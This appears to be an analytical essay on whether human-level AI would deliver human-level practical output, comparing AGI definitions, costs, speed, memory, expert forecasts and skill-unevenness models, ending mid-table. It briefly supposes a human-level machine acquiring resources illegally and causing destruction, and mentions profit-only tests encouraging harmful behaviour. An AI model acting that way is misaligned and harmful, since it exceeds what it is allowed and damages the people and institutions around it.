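# Whether Human-Level AI Would Have Human-Level Practical Capability

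## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Human-level AI usually means artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human can do. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives nearly that definition. The definition describes ability but leaves open how much work the machine would finish. A person who can write a sound market analysis may take a week to do it. A machine with the same skill might take an hour, or it might take a month and cost more than the person's salary. The question is therefore whether a machine that matches a person in skill would get as much done as the person, more, or less.

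Forecasters had already raised this question in 2014 and 2015. AI Impacts warned that an early system might be much slower than a human, and Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguished machines that match people at any cost from machines that match them for what a human would cost. The question now applies to deployed systems. Companies charge for these systems by the word, and developers say the systems can work on one task for days.

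Equal skill is still an assumption, and for some work it overstates what AI can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and still judged it to be well below the company's own researchers and engineers at AI research and development. But leading systems already match specialists on many standardised tests, so it makes sense to ask how much practical capability equal skill would give them.

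### Practical capability

Practical capability is the amount of finished, usable work that a system delivers in real conditions, per unit of time and money. The time people spend making the system's output usable counts too. Suppose a competent person in an office writes a memo in two hours. If a system drafts the same memo in five minutes but an editor then needs three hours to find and fix the mistakes, the office spends an hour and five minutes more on each memo by using the system, even if the draft reads well.

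A test score measures something narrower than practical capability. The examiner picks the problem, supplies the material and marks the answer, so the test doesn't measure whether a system can find the right files, notice that the client asked for the wrong thing, or turn the answer into something a colleague can act on. Systems therefore often do better in tests than at work. The reverse can also happen, because a less skilled system may get more work done. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, Filan remarked that the transcription software then on sale did not match his own quality but worked much faster. Whether such software has more or less practical capability than a careful human typist depends on how long someone spends correcting its transcripts and how good a transcript the reader needs.

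Practical capability is also separate from adoption by firms. A firm may decline to use a capable system because of a contract, a regulation or distrust, and another may buy a poor one because its competitors did. Researchers who survey AI experts about future machines deliberately exclude adoption. The definition in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which AI Impacts reproduces, includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Practical capability similarly concerns what a firm would get if it used the system, however many firms actually do. But some delays caused by how a firm is organised do count. If a report cannot go out until a manager approves it, the wait for approval is part of how long the report takes.

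### How a language-model agent runs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, called a token. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the predictions are good. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed.

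Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, distinguishes the knowledge stored in a model's weights during training from the text in its context window. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives a size of up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for the company's current models. The window fills faster than one would think because instructions, documents, search results and the model's own reasoning all take up room.

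When the window is nearly full, the surrounding software can have the model summarize everything so far, then replace the original text with the summary. This lets the work continue, though details may be lost. To carry information from one session to the next, the model writes a note to a file, and the software inserts the note at the start of the later session.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, as Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes. For example, to find last year's sales in a company's records, the model might first request a search of a folder. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the context window. The model uses that result to produce its next request, perhaps to open a spreadsheet, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit the operator has set, such as a maximum number of rounds. Because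 each round builds on earlier ones, Anthropic warns that agents cost more than single replies and that their errors can compound.

A model's weights are a file, so an operator can run many copies at once. A new copy is as skilled as the original as soon as it starts, but it lacks the information in the other copies' context windows, which they have to pass on as text. In a common set-up, one copy splits a task among other copies (subagents) and combines their results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, reports that in the company's own testing this model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and in some cases more than a thousand. The page does not include a measure of how much more work a thousand subagents complete than ten.

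Customers who rent a model directly from its developer usually pay by the token. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, one of its mid-priced models, in which 50,000 tokens in and 15,000 tokens out cost 62.5 cents and the hour of running time adds 8 cents. A long job can cost much more because every round of the loop sends the whole context window through the model again. Text stored from an earlier round costs only a tenth as much on this model. The charge for running time stops while the session waits for a person to reply, whereas an employer still pays a salaried analyst who is waiting for an email.

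Price and speed can also change while skill stays the same. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a fast mode of the same model runs up to 2.5 times as fast for $16 and $80. A customer who switches to fast mode gets more text per hour but half as much per dollar. Which mode has the greater practical capability depends on whether time or money limits the job.

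### What speed, memory and endurance could do

People use "fast" for two properties of an AI system. Serial speed is how quickly one copy completes a chain of steps that must be done in order. Throughput is the total work that all running copies finish in a given time. Running more copies raises throughput but not serial speed, so it helps much more with writing a thousand separate letters than with writing one long proof in which every line depends on the one before.

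An AI model can produce text far faster than a human writer. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens, or about 40 words, per second. An agent can use this speed to make more attempts at a task. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls coding agents "brute force tools" for finding solutions, and notes that they can run the code they write and correct its errors. This works when a program can check which attempts are good. If only a person can judge them, the extra attempts have to wait for that person's review. An agent can also lose its speed advantage by producing pages of reasoning and dozens of tool requests before reaching a decision that an experienced person makes at a glance.

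A bottleneck is a step that does not speed up and so limits the gain from speeding up the others. Anthropic ran into one in its own software development. When the number of changes its staff merged into the shared code each day grew more than tenfold, the system that stores and tracks the code became the biggest obstacle, and the company spent five months moving to a new one. Faster coding did raise output, but part of the gain had to wait for the new system.

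Memory also gives a model both advantages and disadvantages compared with a human. A model with a million-token window can hold the full text of an archive of contracts, while a human reader works from a few pages and a general impression of the rest. This could save days of looking things up. But Anthropic states that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect that engineers call context rot. A larger difference is in learning on the job, which means lasting improvement from experience after training. A human analyst who writes the same kind of report every quarter learns which data source is unreliable and which manager wants the summary first. A model with fixed weights has only the notes that its software carries forward, and these can hold some of what an analyst learns but perhaps not all of it.

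Endurance also has two meanings. The first is working without rest, where a machine has a clear advantage because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. The second is staying on course through a long task, so that the last steps still follow from the goal and the earlier findings. An agent that works all night in the wrong direction wastes tokens and leaves more to fix than a tired person who stopped at six.

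A shortage of memory can cause a failure of endurance. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, ended tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, and that the company's engineers dealt with this by building context resets into the software around the model. It adds that such software rests on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions can become outdated as models improve. Any particular weakness in memory or endurance may therefore be limited to one model in one year.

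### A report that takes 40 hours

For example, an analyst at a manufacturing company has to write a report on whether an important supplier is likely to fail. It takes her 40 hours. She spends 30 of them reading the supplier's accounts, the old contracts and a record of late deliveries, thinking about them, and writing two drafts. She makes no progress on the report in the other 10 hours, while she waits first for a colleague in another department to send the delivery data and later for a manager and a lawyer to approve the text.

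Suppose that a machine matches the analyst's quality on each step. It reads the accounts as well as she does, its draft contains as many mistakes as hers would, and the manager raises the same objections. (As Grace pointed out, a machine with every human skill would in practice surpass people at many of them, but assuming equal quality keeps the comparison simple.) This assumption leaves open how long each step takes the machine, what the machine costs, and whether the steps fit together so that the second draft still answers the question the manager asked on Monday. The machine would also have to wait for the colleague to send the delivery data, just as the analyst would.

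Anthropic already advertises AI for jobs of this size. It claims that Claude Fable 5.2 builds financial reports "that could take a week of effort", but doesn't say how long the model took or how much correction the reports needed. If the analyst starts on Monday morning, her report is ready at the end of Friday. How much sooner would it be ready if the model did her part of the work?

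## Definitions of human-level AI and what they leave open

How soon the supplier report would be ready depends on the definition of "human-level", and most published definitions set a standard for the quality of the work but not for its speed or price. Of seven well-known definitions, two set a price and one mentions speed. Researchers have used some of these definitions in surveys of thousands of AI experts, and the dates the experts give for human-level AI can move by decades when the wording changes.

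### Seven definitions compared

Mark Gubrud introduced the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article about military technologies. His definition, quoted in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They must also acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be useful in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. AGI is now a more common term than human-level AI, and many writers use the two to mean roughly the same thing.

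Other definitions are based on employment. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

AI Impacts has used a stricter definition in its surveys since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Müller and Bostrom used the same name for their weaker definition, so an "HLMI date" can refer to either.) A separate question concerns full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude anything where being human is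 itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the exact wording of both in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Each task's comparison group is adults with the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

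| Definition | Quality | Speed | Cost | Memory | Length of task | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | At least the human brain | Yes, at least the brain's | No | Must acquire knowledge | No | Only where it needs human intelligence |
| Nilsson's employment test | Acceptable in the job | Only what the job demands | No | Only what the job demands | Whole jobs | Yes, where the job includes it |
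| Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | No | No | No | Whole professions | Partly, as "most professions" |
| HLMI | Better than human workers | No | Cheaper than human workers | No | Every task, so long ones too | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Better than human workers | No | Cheaper than human workers | No | Whole occupations | Yes |
| OpenAI Charter | Outperforms humans | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear |
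| Levels of AGI, Competent | Median skilled adult | No | No | Must learn new skills | No | No |

A definition based on jobs partly fills some of these gaps. It implicitly requires a minimum speed, since no restaurant would accept a waiter who took an hour to bring the menu. It also requires some memory, since a bookkeeper has to know what happened to last month's invoices. But these are only minimums, so two machines that both pass the employment test as bookkeepers could differ a thousandfold in how many sets of accounts they finish in a day.

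The word "outperform" in OpenAI's Charter could mean better work, faster work or more work per dollar. It is also uncertain whether the Charter includes physical work. Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that it did not have physical work in mind. They also object to economic definitions because a machine creates economic value only once somebody uses it, and law or public distrust can prevent that. Their framework therefore grades what a system could do, whether or not it is deployed.

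The definitions also differ in which humans they use for comparison. Müller and Bostrom's machine has to match a typical human, DeepMind's a typical skilled adult, and the HLMI machine has to beat human workers at everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists the choice of humans, the choice of tasks, and the conditions of access and effort among the hidden parameters of such definitions. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against five families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three others, including those based on psychological tests and on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines were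 replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them himself, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows that the same systems can count as AGI under some definitions and not others.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the missing parameters into a formula. Write $A$ for the system, $\tau$ for a task, $\mu$ for the distribution from which the tasks come, and $B$ for a budget. $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ is the score the system can expect on one task within that budget, and its generality is the average over tasks:

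$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

The budget $B$ has separate limits for computing, memory, number of attempts, elapsed time and use of outside tools. Most of the definitions in the table set a minimum score and give a rough idea of $\mu$ ("every task", "most professions"), but specify almost nothing about $B$. The same system can reach the minimum score with a month and a data centre but fall short with an hour and a laptop. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI with no stated tasks and budget is undefined rather than false. That seems too strict for ordinary use, since an employer learns something from "she speaks French" even though it has no stated budget either. But to judge how much work a system would get done, one mostly needs to know $B$.

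At least one proposal specifies some of the resources the AI would have. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" gives an AI 100,000 dollars and several months to turn the money into a million. Morris and colleagues include the test in their review but find it narrow, and they worry that aiming only for profit could encourage harmful behaviour.

### At any cost, or at human cost

Grace distinguished between AI that is human-level at any cost and AI that is human-level at human cost. The two meanings differ mainly in budget, but the first also allows any speed, while the second requires a machine to be as cheap as the person it replaces and usable in the same situations.

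The human-cost and any-cost meanings suit different questions. AI Impacts recommends the human-cost meaning for questions about the labour market, very fast economic growth, and AI speeding up AI research. All of these require large numbers of affordable machines. An employer who pays an analyst 100,000 dollars a year would not switch to an equally good machine that costs a million dollars a year. The any-cost meaning is more relevant to how people will react when such a machine first exists, and to whether it might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. A single copy could be enough for either, and a government may respond to it before the price falls.

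Grace thought a machine that matches humans at any cost might plausibly come years before one that does so at human cost, although people often imagine both arriving together. She also thought the earlier machine should arguably be much less exciting economically. AI Impacts noted that few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which would suggest a short gap. It drew no firm conclusion because an early system might also be much slower than a person, and a low hourly price doesn't help much if the job takes a thousand hours.

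How soon a human-level machine could compete with workers on cost depends heavily on its starting price and how fast that price falls. A machine that costs ten billion dollars a year has to become 100,000 times cheaper to compete with a worker paid 100,000 dollars. That would take nearly 17 years if its price halved every year, or five years if it fell tenfold every year. A machine that starts at a million dollars a year would take between one and four years at the same rates. A forecast of human-level AI "at any cost" is therefore of little use for estimating when firms could use it in place of people, unless it includes a starting price.

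### Ten abilities, ten faculties and experts with a time limit

Three more recent definitions give more attention to speed, memory or the length of tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth of its cognitive abilities and in its skill at each. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (released in 2023) and GPT-5 (released in 2025).

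| Ability (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in use | 2 | 4 |
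| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple mental tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The memory tests include remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's earlier correction without a reminder. A large context window can help with some of these tasks while the text is still in it. The scores are about a year old and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these results don't show the current state of AI.

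Language models get a low mark for speed, even though they write much faster than people, because Hendrycks and colleagues use the word in the psychologists' sense, which includes reaction time, scanning a page for a target and moving a mouse pointer as well as reading and writing. The scale also ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that writes 40 words a second gets no more credit than one that writes as fast as a good typist. The score can therefore show that a system is too slow to be human-level, but not how much more work a very fast system would finish.

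Equal weights also make the total less informative for employers. A system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90%, although its lack of memory storage might be the main obstacle to hiring it for many office jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI and "not economy-level AI". They leave out physical skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

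In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also divide intelligence into ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text, movements and computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Researchers would give an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tasks, instructions and tools, then work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. This produces ten separate scores and no overall score. Burnell and colleagues think a system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, while a system below the median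 on even one would probably struggle in some.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because how fast a system responds depends partly on its hardware and network connections, not only on its thinking. They still want researchers to measure speed on every faculty, because a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. They also want researchers to test the complete system, including its tools, because that is what people use, and to test it on whole tasks in the setting where it will work. This approach comes closer to measuring practical capability than the Hendrycks score does, because it measures speed separately and allows speed to exceed the human level, but it still leaves out price.

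AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at problem sets and most of the separate tasks in office jobs, and a one-day AGI at reviewing scientific papers or negotiating business deals. At one month, the tasks include founding a startup and becoming proficient in a new field. Ngo thought that a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can almost always be split into smaller tasks.

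The time limit applies only to the human experts. When a commenter objected that it would be cheating to limit the human to one second while giving the AI unlimited time, Ngo replied that this comparison was the whole point. So a machine that needs a decade to do what an expert does in an hour can still be a one-hour AGI. The time horizon that researchers now use to track AI agents is also based on how long tasks take humans. The t represents the size of the job, and through it how long the system has to stay on course.

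Ngo also set aside how much computing a system would use. He expected that a system able to do a task would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. If he is right, the gap between doing a task at any cost and doing it at human cost shrinks, though it may not close. A system that needs one millionth of the world's computing power to do one person's work uses a negligible share, but all the world's computers could run only a million such systems, about as many workers as one large city has.

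Another objection in the same discussion concerns the knowledge a person has before starting a task. A chess grandmaster's one-second move draws on years of practice, and somebody who has spent two months working out how a strange new machine behaves can answer questions about it at once. The commenter suspected that language models could not build up this kind of understanding during a job, however much text they had read before. Ngo replied that the two months are part of the task, so the example requires a system with a t of months. On his reading, the definition includes learning on the job when t is large but mostly excludes it when t is small.

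### Four cases that divide the definitions

AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year, or about 1.1 million dollars an hour if it runs continuously. If it worked at the analyst's pace, her 30 hours of active work on the supplier report would cost about 34 million dollars. The AI would still be human-level under the definitions of Müller and Bostrom, DeepMind, and Hendrycks and colleagues, and it would qualify as a t-AGI, because none of these definitions includes a price. HLMI and full automation of labour both exclude it. That exclusion is right for anyone interested in office work, but it might be wrong for an intelligence agency with one very important problem to solve.

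Definitions of human-level AI differ on whether to include a machine that is correct and cheap but very slow. If it took a year to do the analyst's 30 hours of work, it would be about 290 times slower than she is. Gubrud's definition would exclude it, and so would the Hendrycks score, where it would lose points for speed. The t-AGI framework would include it. Under HLMI, the answer depends on which tasks are slow, because "every task" includes driving a car and holding a conversation, which nobody can do at that pace. If the machine were slow only at desk work, it would satisfy "better and more cheaply" and nothing in the wording would exclude it. Running more copies would not shorten the wait. Three hundred of them could produce 300 reports a year, but each report would arrive a year after the manager asked for it, and by then the supplier may have gone bankrupt. The machine would be valuable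 for work that can wait, such as a proof that mathematicians have been seeking for decades.

Another possible system works fast but forgets everything overnight. It writes an excellent memo in five minutes and has no memory of it the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues would cap its score at 90%, and on Burnell and colleagues' profile it would fall below the median for memory and probably for learning. It might qualify as a t-AGI for one day but not for one month. It could meet the OpenAI Charter's definition if "most economically valuable work" consisted of tasks that fit into a day or that people could hand over with good notes. DeepMind's framework requires that a system can learn new skills, but not that it retains them. The system's practical capability depends heavily on the job. A translation agency might hardly notice the problem, but the analyst's manager would have to brief it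 again every morning on the lawyer's objections.

AI Impacts also imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but much cheaper. This machine would not count as HLMI, which has to be better as well as cheaper. It would probably pass Nilsson's test, because a slightly worse haircut is still acceptable. The strict definition is a poor guide to economic effects here, because hairdressers would lose their jobs to a machine that never became human-level at cutting hair. But a looser definition can include too much. AI Impacts observes that many existing machines would qualify if a machine counted whenever buyers preferred its product to a human's. It also considers the opposite mistake, a definition that requires machines to win over every customer. If a few diners will always want a human waiter, that definition is too strict, since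 those diners make almost no difference.

The haircut also suggests a way to consider quality and price together. A firm that pays 40 hours' wages for a report may prefer one that is 5% worse and costs $20, provided the mistakes are easy to find. If one mistake could make its main supplier leave, the firm may pay the full wages for the better report. No general definition can specify how much quality to give up for a lower price, because the answer differs for each buyer.

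### What wording does to forecast dates

Since 2016, the AI Impacts surveys have asked researchers about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that researchers in the 2016 round gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years and of automating all jobs within 120 years. The dates changed in later rounds, but the two forecasts remained far apart.

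| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, whose 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, nearly two years after collecting the answers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that about 10% of the invited researchers replied and that the analysis included 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its invitees.

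The gap is hard to justify logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the difference. They mention that only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about labour also came after participants had given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is so hard to automate, they may well have given a later date.

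Another possible explanation is that "every task" makes respondents think of separate pieces of work, each with a clear start and finish. An occupation lasts for years, and the person doing it has to remember things, resume work after interruptions and decide what to do next. Respondents who doubt that machines will manage these parts could sincerely expect HLMI decades before full automation, even though the definitions hardly allow such a gap. This is only a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it.

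Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, half of the participants received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040), and the second within 34 years (by 2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two. A difference of a few years between two forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters disagree.

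People who quote the surveys add to the confusion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the HLMI dates have been reported far more widely than the dates for full automation, and it offers a single estimate that combines the two questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, mistakenly says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain the later date. For both the labour question and the HLMI question, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

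Forecasting platforms that use different definitions get much earlier dates. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). Sarma and colleagues describe the criteria for these questions as capability thresholds, some of which include robotics. These dates don't contradict the HLMI dates, because a system can pass a fixed list of tests long before it can do every task more cheaply than a person.

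The latest expert forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AGI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) answered 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), though panel medians don't combine exactly. Without the condition, the 50% date would be later than 2050.

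Wording can't fully explain the difference between these forecasts either. HLMI is in some ways harder to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, yet the researchers in the December 2024 survey expected it sooner. Different people answered differently worded questions more than a year apart. Only comparisons within one survey come close to isolating the effect of the definition.

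Some researchers think human-level AI already exists under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers from the first days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Of those who answered, 22.3% thought that such a system exists now. The sample is small, but the definition allows that answer because it sets no limit on price or time and doesn't require the system to remember what it did the day before.

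In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts AI's ability and its use separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that.

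## The argument that a human-level machine would already exceed humans

The stricter definitions of human-level AI require a machine to be at least as good as a human at every skill, without limiting how much better it can be. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence reading group*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, argued that the first machine to meet such a definition would be much better than people at many things. She reasoned that machines improve at different skills at different rates, so by the time the last skill reaches human level, most of the others will be well past it.

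Grace repeated the argument in 2015, using arithmetic as her example. A human-level machine built that year would have been much better than people at arithmetic, because computers had surpassed them at it long before. She thought the term "human-level" was misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people on an equal footing, whereas most people would call the real machine "extremely superhuman". AI Impacts likewise expects the first human-level system to be superhuman in practice.

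### A model with ten skills

To illustrate the argument, suppose a machine has ten skills that all start at zero, and people score 100 on each. The slowest-improving skill rises by 10 points a year, the next by 11, and so on up to 19.

| Years | Weakest skill | Average | Best skill | Skills at 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 72.5 | 95 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 87 | 114 | 3 |
| 7 | 70 | 101.5 | 133 | 5 |
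| 8 | 80 | 116 | 152 | 7 |
| 9 | 90 | 130.5 | 171 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 145 | 190 | 10 |

The machine becomes human-level in year 10, when its average is 145 and its best skill is at 190. If $r_i$ is the yearly gain in skill $i$ and $r_{\min}$ is the slowest gain, then at that moment skill $i$ stands at

$$100 \times \frac{r_i}{r_{\min}}$$

The surplus therefore depends on how fast the skills improve relative to one another, not on the overall pace of progress. If every skill improved twice as fast, the machine would reach human level in year 5 with the same average of 145.

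One very slow skill has a large effect. If the slowest skill rises by 5 points a year instead of 10, the machine reaches human level in year 20, when its average score is 280. Its average still passes 100 after about seven years, so for about 13 years it is better than people on average but not yet human-level.

Whether the machine gets more work done than a person depends on how the skills combine. If the work depends on the average, so that a strong skill makes up for a weak one, the machine passed people in year 7. If the work is only as good as the weakest skill, the machine merely matches people in year 10, and its 190 points elsewhere add nothing. The supplier report is closer to the second case, because the manager can't use it if she can't trust the figures, however well it reads. Most jobs probably fall between the two.

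Grace's argument therefore shows that a human-level machine would have more skill than humans. Concluding that it would also produce more work requires a further assumption about how skills combine. The model's points don't provide one, because a skill at 190 does not produce 1.9 times as much work as a skill at 100.

### Whether skills rise together

If all ten skills improved at nearly the same rate, the surplus would be small. With yearly gains between 10 and 10.9 points, the average in year 10 would be only 104.5. Grace assumed that skills develop "independently", but there is a good deal of evidence against that.

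Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the rankings of the same models on different tests. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For tests from different categories, such as maths and coding, it was 0.68. Epoch AI warns that the correlation partly reflects the choice of models, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on nearly any test.

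But correlation between skills does little to weaken the argument. In the ten-skill model, the skills are perfectly correlated over time because each rises by a fixed amount every year, yet the machine still averages 145 when it reaches human level. Correlations describe how models compare with each other, while the argument depends on how far each skill is from human level. Two skills can rise together for years while one stays far ahead of the other.

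The reason the skills rise together matters more. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, all skills depend on one underlying ability, so raising it improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers pay to improve them all. Epoch AI found one dominant dimension, which accounted for about half the variation in test scores, and a much weaker second one. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on the second because they were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. In such a world, the last skill to reach human level may well be one that few customers pay for or that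 developers don't know how to train.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in performance on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for step-by-step reasoning. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the first group contained eight models and the second only four, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

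Progress on work tasks looks broader. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of models' performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect models to complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This is good evidence against the view that skills arrive one by one. But the study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do in text, so it leaves out much of the work where the skills that improve slowest would matter.

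### How uneven current models are

The scores by Hendrycks and colleagues showed a jagged profile, or uneven set of skills, for GPT-5. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how jagged a model is. They take a model's score $x_i$ on task $i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely human scores vary:

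$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A $z_i$ of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the human average, ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. Morris and colleagues cap $z_i$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that extreme scores don't dominate. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all tasks. A model with the same $z_i$ on every task gets an index of 0, however far above or below the human average it is.

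They work through the method for two Google models on a maths competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Maths | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
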